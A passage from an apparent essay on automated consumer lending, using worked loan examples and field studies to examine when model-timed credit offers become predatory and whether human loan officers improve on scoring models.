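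The theory doesn't carry over neatly to a $500 cash advance. Bond and colleagues found that predation is worse when the lender can seize valuable collateral, and these small loans usually have none. But they also assumed that lenders cannot take the borrower's wages, which is the main reason people with good prospects never fall victim in their model. An app that debits a customer's account on payday comes close to taking wages, so even customers with good prospects may be at risk.

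Lenders don't always have the better information. The customer with the severance payment knows that her job has ended, while the software has classified her as doing well. Learning what the lender believes about her would not make her decline the loan. But the lender may know better than she does how long people in her position usually stay out of work and how often these loans end badly for them.

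### A $500 loan that helps one borrower and harms another

In an invented example, a lender offers $500 for a fee of $75 a month. The loan lets the borrower pay her bills on time and avoid $120 in late fees. The lender's model classifies two customers as having a brief cash gap and sends them the same offer on the same day.

The model is right about one of the borrowers. Her pay is late, she repays the $500 and one fee after a month, and she ends up $45 better off.

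The other borrower has lost her job. She avoids the same $120 in late fees, but she can't repay after a month. She pays the $75 fee four times, repays $300 of the principal and then defaults, which costs her another $400 in collection charges and more expensive credit later. She has gained $620 from the $500 loan and the avoided late fees but given up $1,000, so she is $380 worse off.

Let m be the share of borrowers whom the model misreads in this way. The offer does no harm on average as long as

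(1 − m) × 45 ≥ m × 380

which gives a limit of m = 45 ÷ 425, or 10.6%.

Before funding costs, the lender earns $75 from the borrower whose pay was late and $100 from the borrower who lost her job. It lent the second borrower $500 and collected $300 in fees and $300 in principal.

| Share of borrowers misread | Average result for the borrower | Average earnings for the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
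| 0% | $45 gain | $75 |
| 5% | $24 gain | $76 |
| 10.6% | about zero | $78 |
| 20% | $40 loss | $80 |
| 40% | $125 loss | $85 |

As the model gets worse, the lender's earnings rise slightly. A manager who watched only profit would have no reason to look for a problem and might think the model was improving.

This depends on how long a struggling borrower keeps paying. If she paid one fee and then nothing, the lender would lose $425, and its interests would be much closer to hers. The incentive is dangerous when borrowers keep paying long enough to make the lender a profit before they default.

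The 10.6% limit is also sensitive to the assumptions. If default did only $100 of damage, the offer would be harmless on average up to a misreading rate of 36%. If the loan averted $80 in late fees instead of $120, the limit would fall to 1.2%, because borrowers who weren't misread would gain only $5. A lender would need to know what its customers use the money for before it could claim to be below the limit.

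### Can an offer be predatory if nobody meant it?

Intent is a poor test of whether a loan offer is predatory, although the everyday sense of the word implies it. In *Predatory lending definition reveals flaws* (2004), the property news service Inman criticized a mortgage brokers' definition for relying on intent, arguing that a useful definition cannot depend on what the loan originator is thinking. An automated offer may have no originator whose intent anyone could examine.

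Suppose the developers of the model in the example want to reach people with brief cash gaps, and the model makes its mistakes at random. At a misreading rate of 5%, the average borrower gains $24. A few people lose $380 each, but the lender can't tell in advance who they are, and it would be odd to call the offer predatory.

At a misreading rate of 20%, the average borrower loses $40. The working definition doesn't mention intent, so the offer could now count as predatory. This seems harsh on a lender in its first month, which has no way to know the rate, but much less harsh after a year. By then, the lender could phone 200 randomly chosen borrowers. If it found that 40 had lost their jobs before the offer, the true rate would probably be between about 14% and 26%, well above the limit. Because a lender could otherwise avoid the label by not looking, it makes sense to judge the expected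 loss by what its records show, including records no employee has looked at, or what it could cheaply find out.

A less accurate model isn't necessarily safer. In a supplement to their paper, Bond and colleagues let the lender's private forecast sometimes be wrong. If 80% of borrowers have good prospects and the forecast is right 80% of the time, only half of the borrowers with a bad forecast will fail, so their average loss from a given loan is smaller. But the lender is also more willing to lend to them, since some will repay, and the researchers could not say whether predatory loans would become rarer or more common overall.

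The harm is less accidental if the lender trains its model on profit. Suppose the lender in the example sets the software to rank customers by expected earnings per offer, without mentioning job loss. If 30% of customers with a brief gap would accept, an offer to one of them is worth 0.3 × $75, or $22.50. If 60% of those who have lost their jobs would accept, because they have fewer alternatives, an offer to one of them is worth 0.6 × $100, or $60. The software will learn which patterns in the bank feed go with job loss and send offers when it finds them.

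These offers clearly meet the definition. The borrowers lose $380 each, and they are more likely to accept because they have few other options. No one designed the model to find these borrowers, which affects how much blame the lender deserves but not whether the offers are predatory.

It is hard to say how often this happens. A lender with limited funds might avoid it, because $500 tied up for four months would earn $100, while the same $500 lent to people with brief gaps could earn $75 each month. The incentive is stronger for a lender with plenty of money and too few customers. In Malawi, the scoring company gave each Airtel customer a "predicted profitability" value. Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that it actually predicted repayment. But they add that the most profitable customers were those who repaid late and incurred fees, so they expect later versions to take this into account.

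A lender can profit from a group of borrowers with very high losses. In *Application to Form Enova Interim Bank, NA and to Acquire a Target* (2026), a letter urging US regulators to refuse the lender Enova a national bank charter, the National Consumer Law Center calculates that Enova wrote off consumer loans worth 52% of its average outstanding balance in 2024. That doesn't mean 52% of borrowers defaulted, because the same money can be lent several times in a year. One of Enova's brands advertises a $600 loan with payments of about $100 every two weeks, for a total of $1,453. After seven payments, the borrower has paid more than she received, with about half the payments left. The letter comes from an opponent of the company and doesn't show that any model seeks out people who will default, but it does show why a lender might not mind a model that did.

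In the remaining case, the lender learns from an internal review that its model misreads 20% of borrowers, and that excluding them would cost $20,000 in earnings on every 1,000 loans. Management leaves the model unchanged. This is the easiest case to judge, even though nobody intended harm and the errors began as honest mistakes. The lender now has information that would lead many of its customers to decline the loan, and it withholds that information and keeps the revenue, which fits Bond and colleagues' definition almost exactly.

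Averages can hide this problem. The lender might find that the model misreads only 5% of customers overall but 30% of those whose last paycheck was unusually large. The average customer would gain $24, while the average customer in the second group would lose about $83. If the lender can identify that group from data it already holds, it should apply the test to the group separately. Some evidence from mortgages suggests that this matters. In most of its analysis, *Predatory lending and the subprime crisis* found little sign that predatory lending had raised default rates, but default rates were about a third higher among the borrowers the researchers thought most susceptible.

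### Why the timing matters

By choosing when to offer a loan, a lender can get more people to accept it without changing the terms. This is partly because people sometimes need money urgently. Someone whose car broke down this morning finds it harder to refuse a loan than she did last week. In Bond and colleagues' model, a homeowner with a more urgent expense is more willing to risk losing her house to pay for it, so harmful loans become more common. But each harmful loan does her somewhat less damage, because the money paid for something she badly needed. An offer made at a bad moment is therefore not always exploitative, since a loan may help most when it is hardest to refuse.

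Another reason is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now compared with anything later. Suppose a customer discounts everything in the future by 30%, and a loan would let her buy something worth $60 to her at a cost of $75 next month. If the lender offers it a week in advance, she discounts both amounts equally and refuses, because 60 is less than 75. If the lender offers it when she is standing in the shop, the $60 counts in full and the $75 feels like $52.50, so she accepts. A model that times the offer for when she is in the shop can therefore get her to accept a loan she would have refused a week earlier.

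An unsolicited offer also makes the customer less likely to compare loans. Someone who taps a button in a banking app may see only that offer, while someone who goes looking for a loan will often see more than one. In *AI Innovation for Credit*, a set of slides for a Boston Fed conference, Morse (2024) cites research finding that only half of borrowers shop around, and that those who do get lower mortgage rates. Morse also lists predicting income or expense distress among the uses of AI that could make lending more profitable, and warns that lenders could tailor offers to how much they expect a customer to shop around. The slides list possibilities and don't measure how many lenders do this.

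Bond and colleagues found that competition usually makes predatory lending rarer or less severe, because a rival without the private forecast will undercut the lender that has it. But a rival can't undercut an offer the customer accepts before looking at others. In their model, competition can also make predatory lending worse by reducing what the lender would earn from leaving the old loan in place, but this exception seems specific to mortgages.

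Present bias isn't equally strong everywhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, cite earlier research in which inexperienced US payday borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow. The Nigerian applicants in their own study overestimated their future borrowing. On average, they put their chance of borrowing from the lender in the next 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did.

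### Evidence on speed

The best evidence that a few hours can matter comes from Mexico. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, studied an online lender that makes loans of about $75 to $150 for seven to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%. The lender sent out money in batches, two to four times a day at irregular hours, so anyone who just missed one batch had to wait for the next. Borrowers did not know about the batches, so those who applied just before and just after a cutoff should have been similar in other respects. Comparing these two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomized experiment.

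The researchers studied 11,512 approved loans to 7,206 borrowers. Missing a batch added an average of 9.8 hours to the wait, roughly doubling it from ten hours, and raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points. Since 26.7% of loans ended in default, this amounts to about 21% fewer defaults. A simple comparison of fast and slow loans would have given the opposite result, because slow loans were repaid less often overall. One possible reason is that applications with mistakes take longer to process and the people who make those mistakes are worse at repaying.

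Burlando and colleagues don't know for certain why the delay helped. They suggest that the wait gave borrowers time to talk to a spouse or drop a plan such as gambling, so they used the money differently. The effect came mainly from married borrowers whose money arrived the next day. Cancellations don't explain it, since almost nobody canceled.

The researchers had to estimate the cutoff times because the lender did not record them. They found that more borrowers repaid, but could not tell whether borrowers were better off. The delay also came after borrowers had applied and been approved, so the study shows that timing affects what people do with a loan. It does not show whether an unprompted offer at a bad moment leads people to take a loan they would otherwise have refused. The result does bear on waiting periods as a remedy, since the lender's profit per loan rose with the delay and slower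 lending therefore need not cost it money.

### What happened to people who got instant credit

Several studies in Africa have tested whether people with access to fast, high-priced loans end up worse off than similar people without access, and have mostly not found that they do. This is evidence against the view that such loans are usually predatory in the sense that borrowers can expect to lose by taking them.

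The Nigerian study is the strongest because it randomized who got credit. The lender scores applicants with data from their smartphones and charges 15% to 22% a month. From August 2019 to February 2020, it put 46,937 new applicants into a trial and approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to pass the usual threshold. About three months later, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 1,618 of the applicants by phone.

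Automatic approval improved subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because people reported fewer symptoms of depression. The researchers compare this large effect with those of cash transfers and antipoverty programs that cost 10 to 20 times as much. They found no large effects in either direction on income, spending or the ability to withstand shocks. Of the customers surveyed, 94% did not regret taking a loan. The gains seemed largest for people who were unemployed or had low credit scores, although the sample was too small to be sure.

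That last result fits poorly with the $500 example, in which the person without a job is the one who loses. But the loans were very different. The first loan in the trial averaged about $15, and total borrowing over three months averaged about $56. The lender charged no late fee, and a borrower who defaulted lost only the right to borrow from it again. Most of the harm in the example comes from repeated fees and the consequences of default, and this loan had little of either. The researchers also point out that the results may not hold over a longer period. Only 3.4% of the people in the trial took the survey, and they had chosen to respond to a text message, so the most distressed borrowers could be missing.

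The evidence on access from Malawi and Kenya isn't randomized. In Malawi, Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people with credit scores just above and just below the threshold for a Kutchova loan. Of those just below, 55% were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those just above. Most other measures also favored those just above, but the estimates were too uncertain to be strong evidence. The loans were tiny, totaling about $5.70 per borrower over nine months.

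Yet this was the loan with the misleading late fee, and borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. Some paid the late fee even though they had enough money in their mobile account to repay the loan. Deception and avoidable costs were both common, but the average borrower seems to have been no worse off, and possibly a little better off. The loan would therefore be predatory under a definition based on deception, but not under one based on expected loss.

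The Malawian researchers ran a randomized trial in which some customers received a 15-minute phone lesson about the loan's costs and risks. The trial did not randomize access to credit. Customers who received the lesson understood the terms better but borrowed slightly more, and their chance of defaulting at least once rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%. The trial isn't a clean test of full disclosure, because the lesson quoted the official 2.5% late fee and the researchers did not yet know the real one. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people take these loans mainly because they don't know what the loans cost.

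Björkegren and colleagues summarize an earlier study of M-Shwari, a Kenyan phone loan at 7.5% a month. That study also compared people on either side of a credit score threshold, and it found small and generally positive effects, especially on households' ability to cope with shocks. *Mobile Instant Credit*, a research review by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports modest gains in well-being and no evidence of harm to the average consumer. But it also cites a report that credit bureaus had negative listings for 3.2 million Kenyans by 2020, with mobile loans behind most of the defaults. These findings can both be true if many people gain a little and a minority lose a lot, as in the $500 example when the misreading rate is below 10.6%.

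These studies make it hard to argue that instant credit is predatory in itself. They are weaker evidence about larger loans to people in richer countries, who can lose more by defaulting and usually have other ways to borrow.

### Cash-advance apps

Recent US figures on cash-advance apps look worse. In the opinion column *Don't Let Predatory Debt Traps Rob the Holiday Season's Joy*, Crowell reports results from a CRL policy brief. Users took an average of two loans in their first month and four in their twelfth. Overdrafts on their checking accounts rose by 56% on average after they used an advance. Most users also owed money to several apps at some point in their first year, so more than one lender had a claim on the same paycheck. Crowell works for CRL, which campaigns for strict limits on the price of these products.

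The extra overdrafts would be strong evidence of harm if the advances caused them, but people start using advances when they are running short of money, so someone whose finances are getting worse will tend to have more of both even if neither causes the other. A 56% increase also means little without the starting level, because it could be a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 overdrafts a month or from two to three. Comparing people just above and just below an app's approval threshold, as in Malawi, would be more convincing.

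Companies describe their own products more favorably. Block cites its high repayment rate and its checks on repeat borrowing, and Dave cites its $15 cap on fees. These points don't disprove the overdraft figures, since an app that collects on payday can be repaid by customers who go overdrawn a few days later. Dave's cap also applies to each advance separately, so four advances in a month could cost $60.

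None of these studies compares an offer timed by a model with the same offer sent on another day. The Nigerian applicants had installed a lending app and applied, the Kenyan and Malawian studies varied who was eligible, and the Mexican borrowers had already won approval when the delay began. A direct test would take the customers the model selects for an offer today, delay a random half of the offers by two weeks, and compare both groups' overdrafts, missed bills and other debts six months later. Many lenders would be familiar with this method. The Nigerian lender already ran randomized tests as part of its normal business, and it would have to add data on how its customers fared with their other creditors.

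## Whether loan officers improve on the model

A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions might catch harmful offers and borrowers the model has misjudged. This would work only if officers notice things the model misses and make fewer new mistakes than they correct.

Researchers have made three comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first has people and a model judge similar applications separately, which shows which of the two a lender should choose if it can have only one. Models have mostly done better than people in these studies, but this doesn't show how well people decide with a model's help. The second comparison therefore tests whether a person who sees the model's recommendation decides better than the model alone, since the person might correct its errors or overrule its good recommendations. The third compares giving staff more and less freedom to depart from the model,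 and may be the most useful where they already work with one. The evidence on people who work with a model is mixed.

### People against models

The cleanest comparison comes from car loans. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied 140,000 applications randomly assigned to either a human underwriter or a program. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 10% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, for example, about 9.3% of the program's would. The program's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit probably came from borrowers paying more.

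*Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. This weakens the case for giving software the easy cases and people the hard ones. The gap was also wider where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, for instance because underpricing a loan could help to win the customer. Jansen and colleagues explain in a supplement that the underwriters worked from guidelines on how to weigh a borrower's credit score, income and other risk factors. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well people combine recorded facts, and is weaker evidence about what they could learn from a long conversation with the borrower.

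Khoei notes that some car lenders process a large share of applications automatically while others still rely mostly on people. Lenders that rely on people may do so because they worry about how a model will perform when the economy changes.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese lender that had no scoring model, so he built one to compare with its officers. He had data on more than 30,000 small-business loans from 2011 to 2015, averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000). The lender charged everyone roughly the same interest rate and assigned applicants to officers at random. After accepting an applicant, an officer mainly had to decide how much to lend.

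Liu trained a machine learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment. For the remaining loans, he kept the sizes that the officers had chosen each month but reassigned the largest to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk, without giving anyone more than they had requested. He estimated that this reshuffling would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. Nobody made the reshuffled loans, so the figure depends on his estimate of how a loan's size affects repayment. The 38% figure comes from the 2020 draft of an article that Liu published in 2022.

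The officers had the same recorded facts as the model but used fewer of them. Liu found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while individual officers relied on 25 to 56. The officers also tended to weigh each fact separately, whereas the model could learn how facts interact, for example that education matters more in some industries than in others.

Officers also overreacted to striking figures, such as a large drop in cash flow. They gave borrowers with very bad accounting figures smaller loans than their risk justified. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. If one borrower in ten defaults overall, having such a figure raises the risk of default from 10% to about 16.5%, so about five out of six of these borrowers would still repay.

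But the officers also had soft information, meaning facts learned from conversation or acquaintance that are hard to record as data. They could look at photographs of the business and phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers, which they did in about half of the cases. To estimate how much this mattered, Liu fitted a separate model to each officer's past decisions and treated whatever the recorded facts could not explain as soft information. Some of this unexplained part may have been whim, but it strongly predicted how the loans turned out, which whim alone would not do.

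Officers gathered more soft information after they saw an unusual figure, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, because it gave them a reason to phone the borrower. A similar call could settle whether the $7,200 payment in the earlier example was a bonus or severance pay. The officers' tendency to focus on striking numbers made them worse at weighing the numbers, but it also led them to ask about the right cases.

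### A lender that brought people back

If loan officers use recorded facts less well than a model does but can learn facts that aren't recorded, a lender might do best by combining the two. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that tried this in China's Zhejiang province, where it lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final decision.

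The company did so because the model was rejecting so many people that the business had trouble growing, not to protect borrowers. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky applicants enough to cover the expected losses. The researchers' later conference slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, add that the company wanted to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more. The officers were therefore largely looking for good borrowers among those the model would turn down. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024.

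The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests an amount, rate and term even when it recommends rejection. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, together with the employee who handled the application, and makes the decision. In the 18,490 loans that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the officers were on average more generous than the model in every respect.

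| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Annual interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Lender's profit | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

This generosity cost the lender little. Compared with the model's recommendations, the officers' decisions reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount borrowed. The median effect was close to zero, and the officers did better than the model on 52% of loans. The average is lower than the median because the officers' worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme results, the largest loss was 27% of the amount borrowed and the largest gain was 11%.

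The lender didn't follow the model's recommendations, so the researchers had to estimate what it would have earned if it had. In their worked example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it, which earned the lender 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that with half the credit line, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule. That would have earned 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

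With this method, an officer who lends more than the model recommends tends to look good if the borrower repays and bad if the borrower defaults. The method also credits the model with profits on loans it would have rejected. If the company had rejected these applicants, it would have earned nothing from them, though it could have lent the money to someone else. When the researchers instead used the average rate on other recent loans for these cases, their findings about when officers do better or worse still held. But the average loss of 0.5% is a poor guide to what the company would gain by going back to software alone.

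### When the officers helped

Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which officers added more or less profit than usual. They treated officers' written justifications for their decisions as evidence of soft information. Each figure in the table compares loans in the given circumstance with other loans, as a share of the amount borrowed.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
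| --- | --- | --- |
| **Soft information** | | |
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 points |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 points |
| Comment is unusually long | 26.9% | +0.52 points |
| Comment mentions suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 points |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 points |
| **Personal ties and targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 points |
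| Rate is no higher than the sales employee suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 points |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 points |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 points |
| **Complexity and fatigue** | | |
| Borrower has unpaid loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 points |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 points |
| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 points |
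| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 points |

The comments show the kind of facts that officers learned. One comment was that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another was that a client with a lawsuit pending was the plaintiff, which shows how a conversation can prevent a misreading.

Personal ties seem to have made officers too lenient. Targets had a similar effect, and the company added to the pressure by showing each officer's approvals on a large screen in real time. The result for low interest rates is less convincing because a lower rate reduces profit directly, and the researchers only infer that an officer who agrees to one has a personal connection with the sales employee.

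The loss was largest for borrowers who already owed money elsewhere. This fits the car-loan experiment, in which people did worse on complicated loans, and suggests that a model's recommendation does not remove the difficulty. Fatigue mattered less, with small effects that were no longer clear once the researchers considered all the circumstances together.

Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that when loan officers at a large US credit union were busy, decisions that relied on soft information led to worse loans. Loumioti told MIT Sloan that soft information generally improves credit decisions, but that limits on officers' attention and judgment can cancel the benefit. A lender that wants its staff to find out more about borrowers may therefore have to give them fewer cases.

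Changing how the lender rewards its officers can also help. From July 2024, the Zhejiang company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on that officer's loans over the previous 12 months. Soft information then added more to profit, and hometown ties did less damage. But the pressure from falling behind colleagues did not ease, and complexity and fatigue did more harm than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new policy made the work more demanding. The two periods also differed in other ways, so the policy may not explain all of the change.

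A manager could not use these circumstances to predict which decisions will go wrong, because any one of them, even combined with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, explains only about 1% to 2% of the variation in what officers contributed.

### The loans that officers refused

Chen and colleagues could study only the loans that officers approved. They had no data on applicants the model would have accepted but an officer turned down, although preventing bad loans is one of the main reasons to have a person check.

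Suppose a model approves 100 people for loans on the same terms as the car repair loan, $600 with an $80 fee. After talking to them, an officer refuses ten. If six of the ten would have defaulted without repaying anything, the refusals save the lender $3,600 and cost it $320 in fees from the other four. A study of only the loans that were made would not count this net gain of $3,280, or the cost if the officer had instead refused ten good customers out of prejudice.

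The study can show that officers sometimes find good borrowers whom the model underrated, but it can't show how often they stop a loan to someone whom the model overrated. An officer who learns that an applicant has just lost her job, for example, will probably refuse the loan, and the case will never enter the data.

### More freedom to override

Lenders that already let staff depart from the model need to decide how easy to make it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All of them used a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider, set to the recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect their own knowledge.

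The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the other suppliers did. They shifted credit between customers without lending more in total. Afterwards, their customers' payment behavior and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. The extra discretion therefore reduced credit risk on average.

The improvement came only from private firms with no public accounts and no social media, about which the platform could find little. The slider made no difference to the risk on public companies or on private firms that used social media. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with more discretion took on more risk, but they also received more orders afterwards. They may have accepted the risk on purpose to win business, which would be a mistake only if they cared only about repayment.

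The random assignment makes this good evidence that discretion caused the changes. It doesn't show that people beat the model, because the suppliers without the slider also made their own decisions with the model's help. Trade credit also differs from a personal loan because it is tied to a sale of goods and carries no explicit interest rate. Costello and colleagues could follow the results only briefly, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

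A lender knows more about a consumer who has linked a bank account than about a private firm with no public records. If the pattern carries over to consumers, extra discretion would help less with such a consumer, except when the account doesn't show an important fact, such as a recent job loss.

### When people accept or resist the model's advice

Discretion helps only if loan officers use it in the right cases. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, could turn their review into a formality.

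*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from hiring. The bankers saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. The borrowers were members of the public who had earlier played a game in which each received a loan worth about €4.30, which then tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had paid back.

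Some participants chose without help, while others saw recommendations from one of two models. One model used gender and nationality and strongly favored men, and the other ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the two models equally often, and their review did not prevent the discrimination.

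The model that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants sometimes overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, German and Italian participants had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Even if an employer or bank removes a bias from its model, its staff could therefore reintroduce it.

Automation bias may be only part of the explanation. Participants' choices reflected their own stated preferences about as much with a model as without one, so they had not simply left the decision to the model. The discriminatory model was also more accurate in the banking task, at 91.7% against 84.5%, and the bankers earned more if they picked people who repaid. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on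 when to override the model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough and that organizations should also monitor outcomes and give staff data on their own possible biases.

The sums were small, and the bankers could not speak to the borrowers or ask for documents. The experiment is good evidence that people may not correct a bias even after a warning, but much weaker evidence about whether an officer who can phone a borrower would discover an error in the model's assessment of her.

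In real banks, managers sometimes resist a model instead. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, cite a study at a large bank in which most managers kept their views after seeing an algorithm's findings. Their own data cover 37,449 risk ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. Managers there often changed the scorecard's rating, usually to a riskier one. They made most of their changes in the middle of the scale, where it is easiest to argue for either decision.

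Harding and Vasconcelos then trained algorithms that correctly predicted the managers' final ratings more than 95% of the time. The algorithms used financial data and recorded judgments about matters such as the quality of a firm's management. Much of what looks like intuition may therefore be a fairly regular response to information already on file, though someone still had to judge the management first. The researchers didn't test whether the managers' changes were correct. Their data include only 359 defaults, and the bank often renegotiated loans before they went bad.

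### Starting from the score

A loan officer who disagrees with a model's estimate may still adjust it too little because of anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgments close to a number seen first.

Suppose the model gives the warehouse worker a 9% risk of default. An officer calls her and learns that her employer is cutting shifts. If he had never seen the score, he would put her risk at 20%. Because he has seen it, he gives the score three-quarters of the weight and his own judgment one-quarter, and settles on 11.75%. The lender's cutoff is 11.8%, so he approves the loan. He adjusted the estimate in the right direction, but by too little to change the outcome.

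Loan officers are often right to give weight to the model's score, since models usually handle recorded facts better than people do. But doing so is a mistake when the officer has learned something that makes the score out of date. If an applicant's employer has already cut their shifts, a risk estimate based on six months of full pay deserves little weight.

The slider experiment may have involved anchoring, because the slider started at the recommended limit. But every supplier saw a recommendation, so the results can't separate an irrational pull toward that number from reasonable trust in the platform's data. The Joint Research Centre's participants chose between pairs of people instead of estimating a probability, so their choices don't measure anchoring to a number either. Researchers could test for anchoring directly by having a random half of loan officers write down their own estimates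 before seeing the score, showing the other half the score first, and comparing both groups' final estimates with what borrowers later repaid. The test should include cases in which the score is badly wrong, because on typical cases officers would mostly do well by agreeing with the model.

### Long relationships and scoring models

Banks also gain soft information over years of dealing with the same customer. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) examined how this relationship lending changes when banks use AI in credit scoring, in a Bank for International Settlements working paper titled *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*. They studied 124 Italian banks and about 170,000 firms in 2019 and 2020, and used the length of each banking relationship as a rough measure of soft information.

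Before the pandemic, banks without AI scoring gave less new credit to firms with longer relationships and charged them higher rates, probably because these firms could not easily move to a bank that knew them less well. During the pandemic, these banks offered such firms more credit at lower rates.

In normal times, banks with AI scoring treated long-standing customers better than other banks did, apparently because better scoring limited their power over customers who could not easily switch lenders. They did not improve that treatment during the pandemic, when AI scoring weakened the protection that a long relationship usually gives. A moderate increase in the length of a firm's banking relationships was associated with 5% more term loans during the crisis, but only about 2% more if a bank with AI scoring supplied half of the firm's credit.

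The study has no data on what individual loan officers did, or on whether anyone used the AI system in a particular decision. Only nine of the banks used AI scoring at the start and 14 at the end, and larger banks were more likely to adopt it. Gambacorta and colleagues compare loans to the same firm from different banks, which removes many differences between borrowers. But the length of a firm's relationship with a bank may reflect habit or a lack of alternatives as well as the bank's knowledge of the firm.

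### Profit, default and the borrower's interests

Most of this research measures success from the lender's side. Liu estimated profit, Chen and colleagues measured it, and Jansen and colleagues measured profit and default. Costello and colleagues measured payment behavior, credit scores and sales, and the Joint Research Centre measured bias. Gambacorta and colleagues come closest to measuring the borrower's interests, because they also looked at firms' investment and employment. In the crisis, firms with longer banking relationships did better on both, but having an AI bank as the main lender slightly reduced the benefit. None of these studies measures whether taking out a loan left a person better off.

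Fewer defaults generally help both lenders and borrowers, but profit can rise at the borrower's expense. The Zhejiang officers charged an average of 3.64 percentage points less than the model recommended, which saves a borrower about 3,640 yuan in interest on 100,000 yuan owed for a year. Chen and colleagues count this saving as a loss because it reduces the lender's profit. Officers may have helped borrowers from their home provinces by being lenient, but they may also have harmed borrowers by adding large, profitable loans to their existing debts. Because the officers also lent more and for longer, the data cannot show whether borrowers gained overall.

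The studies don't directly measure how often officers notice that the model has misread a borrower's situation either. There is some indirect evidence, since the Zhejiang officers did better when they could explain a lawsuit, and Liu's officers sought more information when a number looked odd. A direct measure would require checking each borrower's actual circumstances on the day of the decision, for example with employment records, and counting how many of the model's misreadings the officer caught.

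An average effect on profit can't replace that count. Suppose officers review 1,000 loans, and the model has mistaken severance pay for a bonus in 20 of them. The officers catch 15 of these errors and save the lender $960 each time, as in the earlier example, or $14,400 in all. On the other 980 loans, they make small changes that cost the lender an average of $15 each, or $14,700 in all. On average, the officers lose the lender 30 cents per loan, even though they kept 15 people who had lost their jobs from taking on debt they probably could not repay.

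## What counts as a routine case

In that example, the officers did useful work on 20 loans and caused minor problems on the other 980. The lender would do better to leave the 980 to software, but it doesn't know in advance which loans they are. It needs a way to recognize a routine case, meaning one in which a wrong automated decision is both unlikely and easy for lender and borrower to correct. Small loan amounts, familiar customers and high model confidence are all fallible signs of a routine case.

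### Small, familiar or confidently scored

A small loan limits the lender's loss, but the borrower can lose more than the loan is worth to her. In the earlier $500 example, the borrower who had lost her job ended up $380 worse off. A limit on the size of each loan also does not limit repeated borrowing. Someone who takes a $100 advance every week for a $5 fee pays $260 a year to borrow the same $100.

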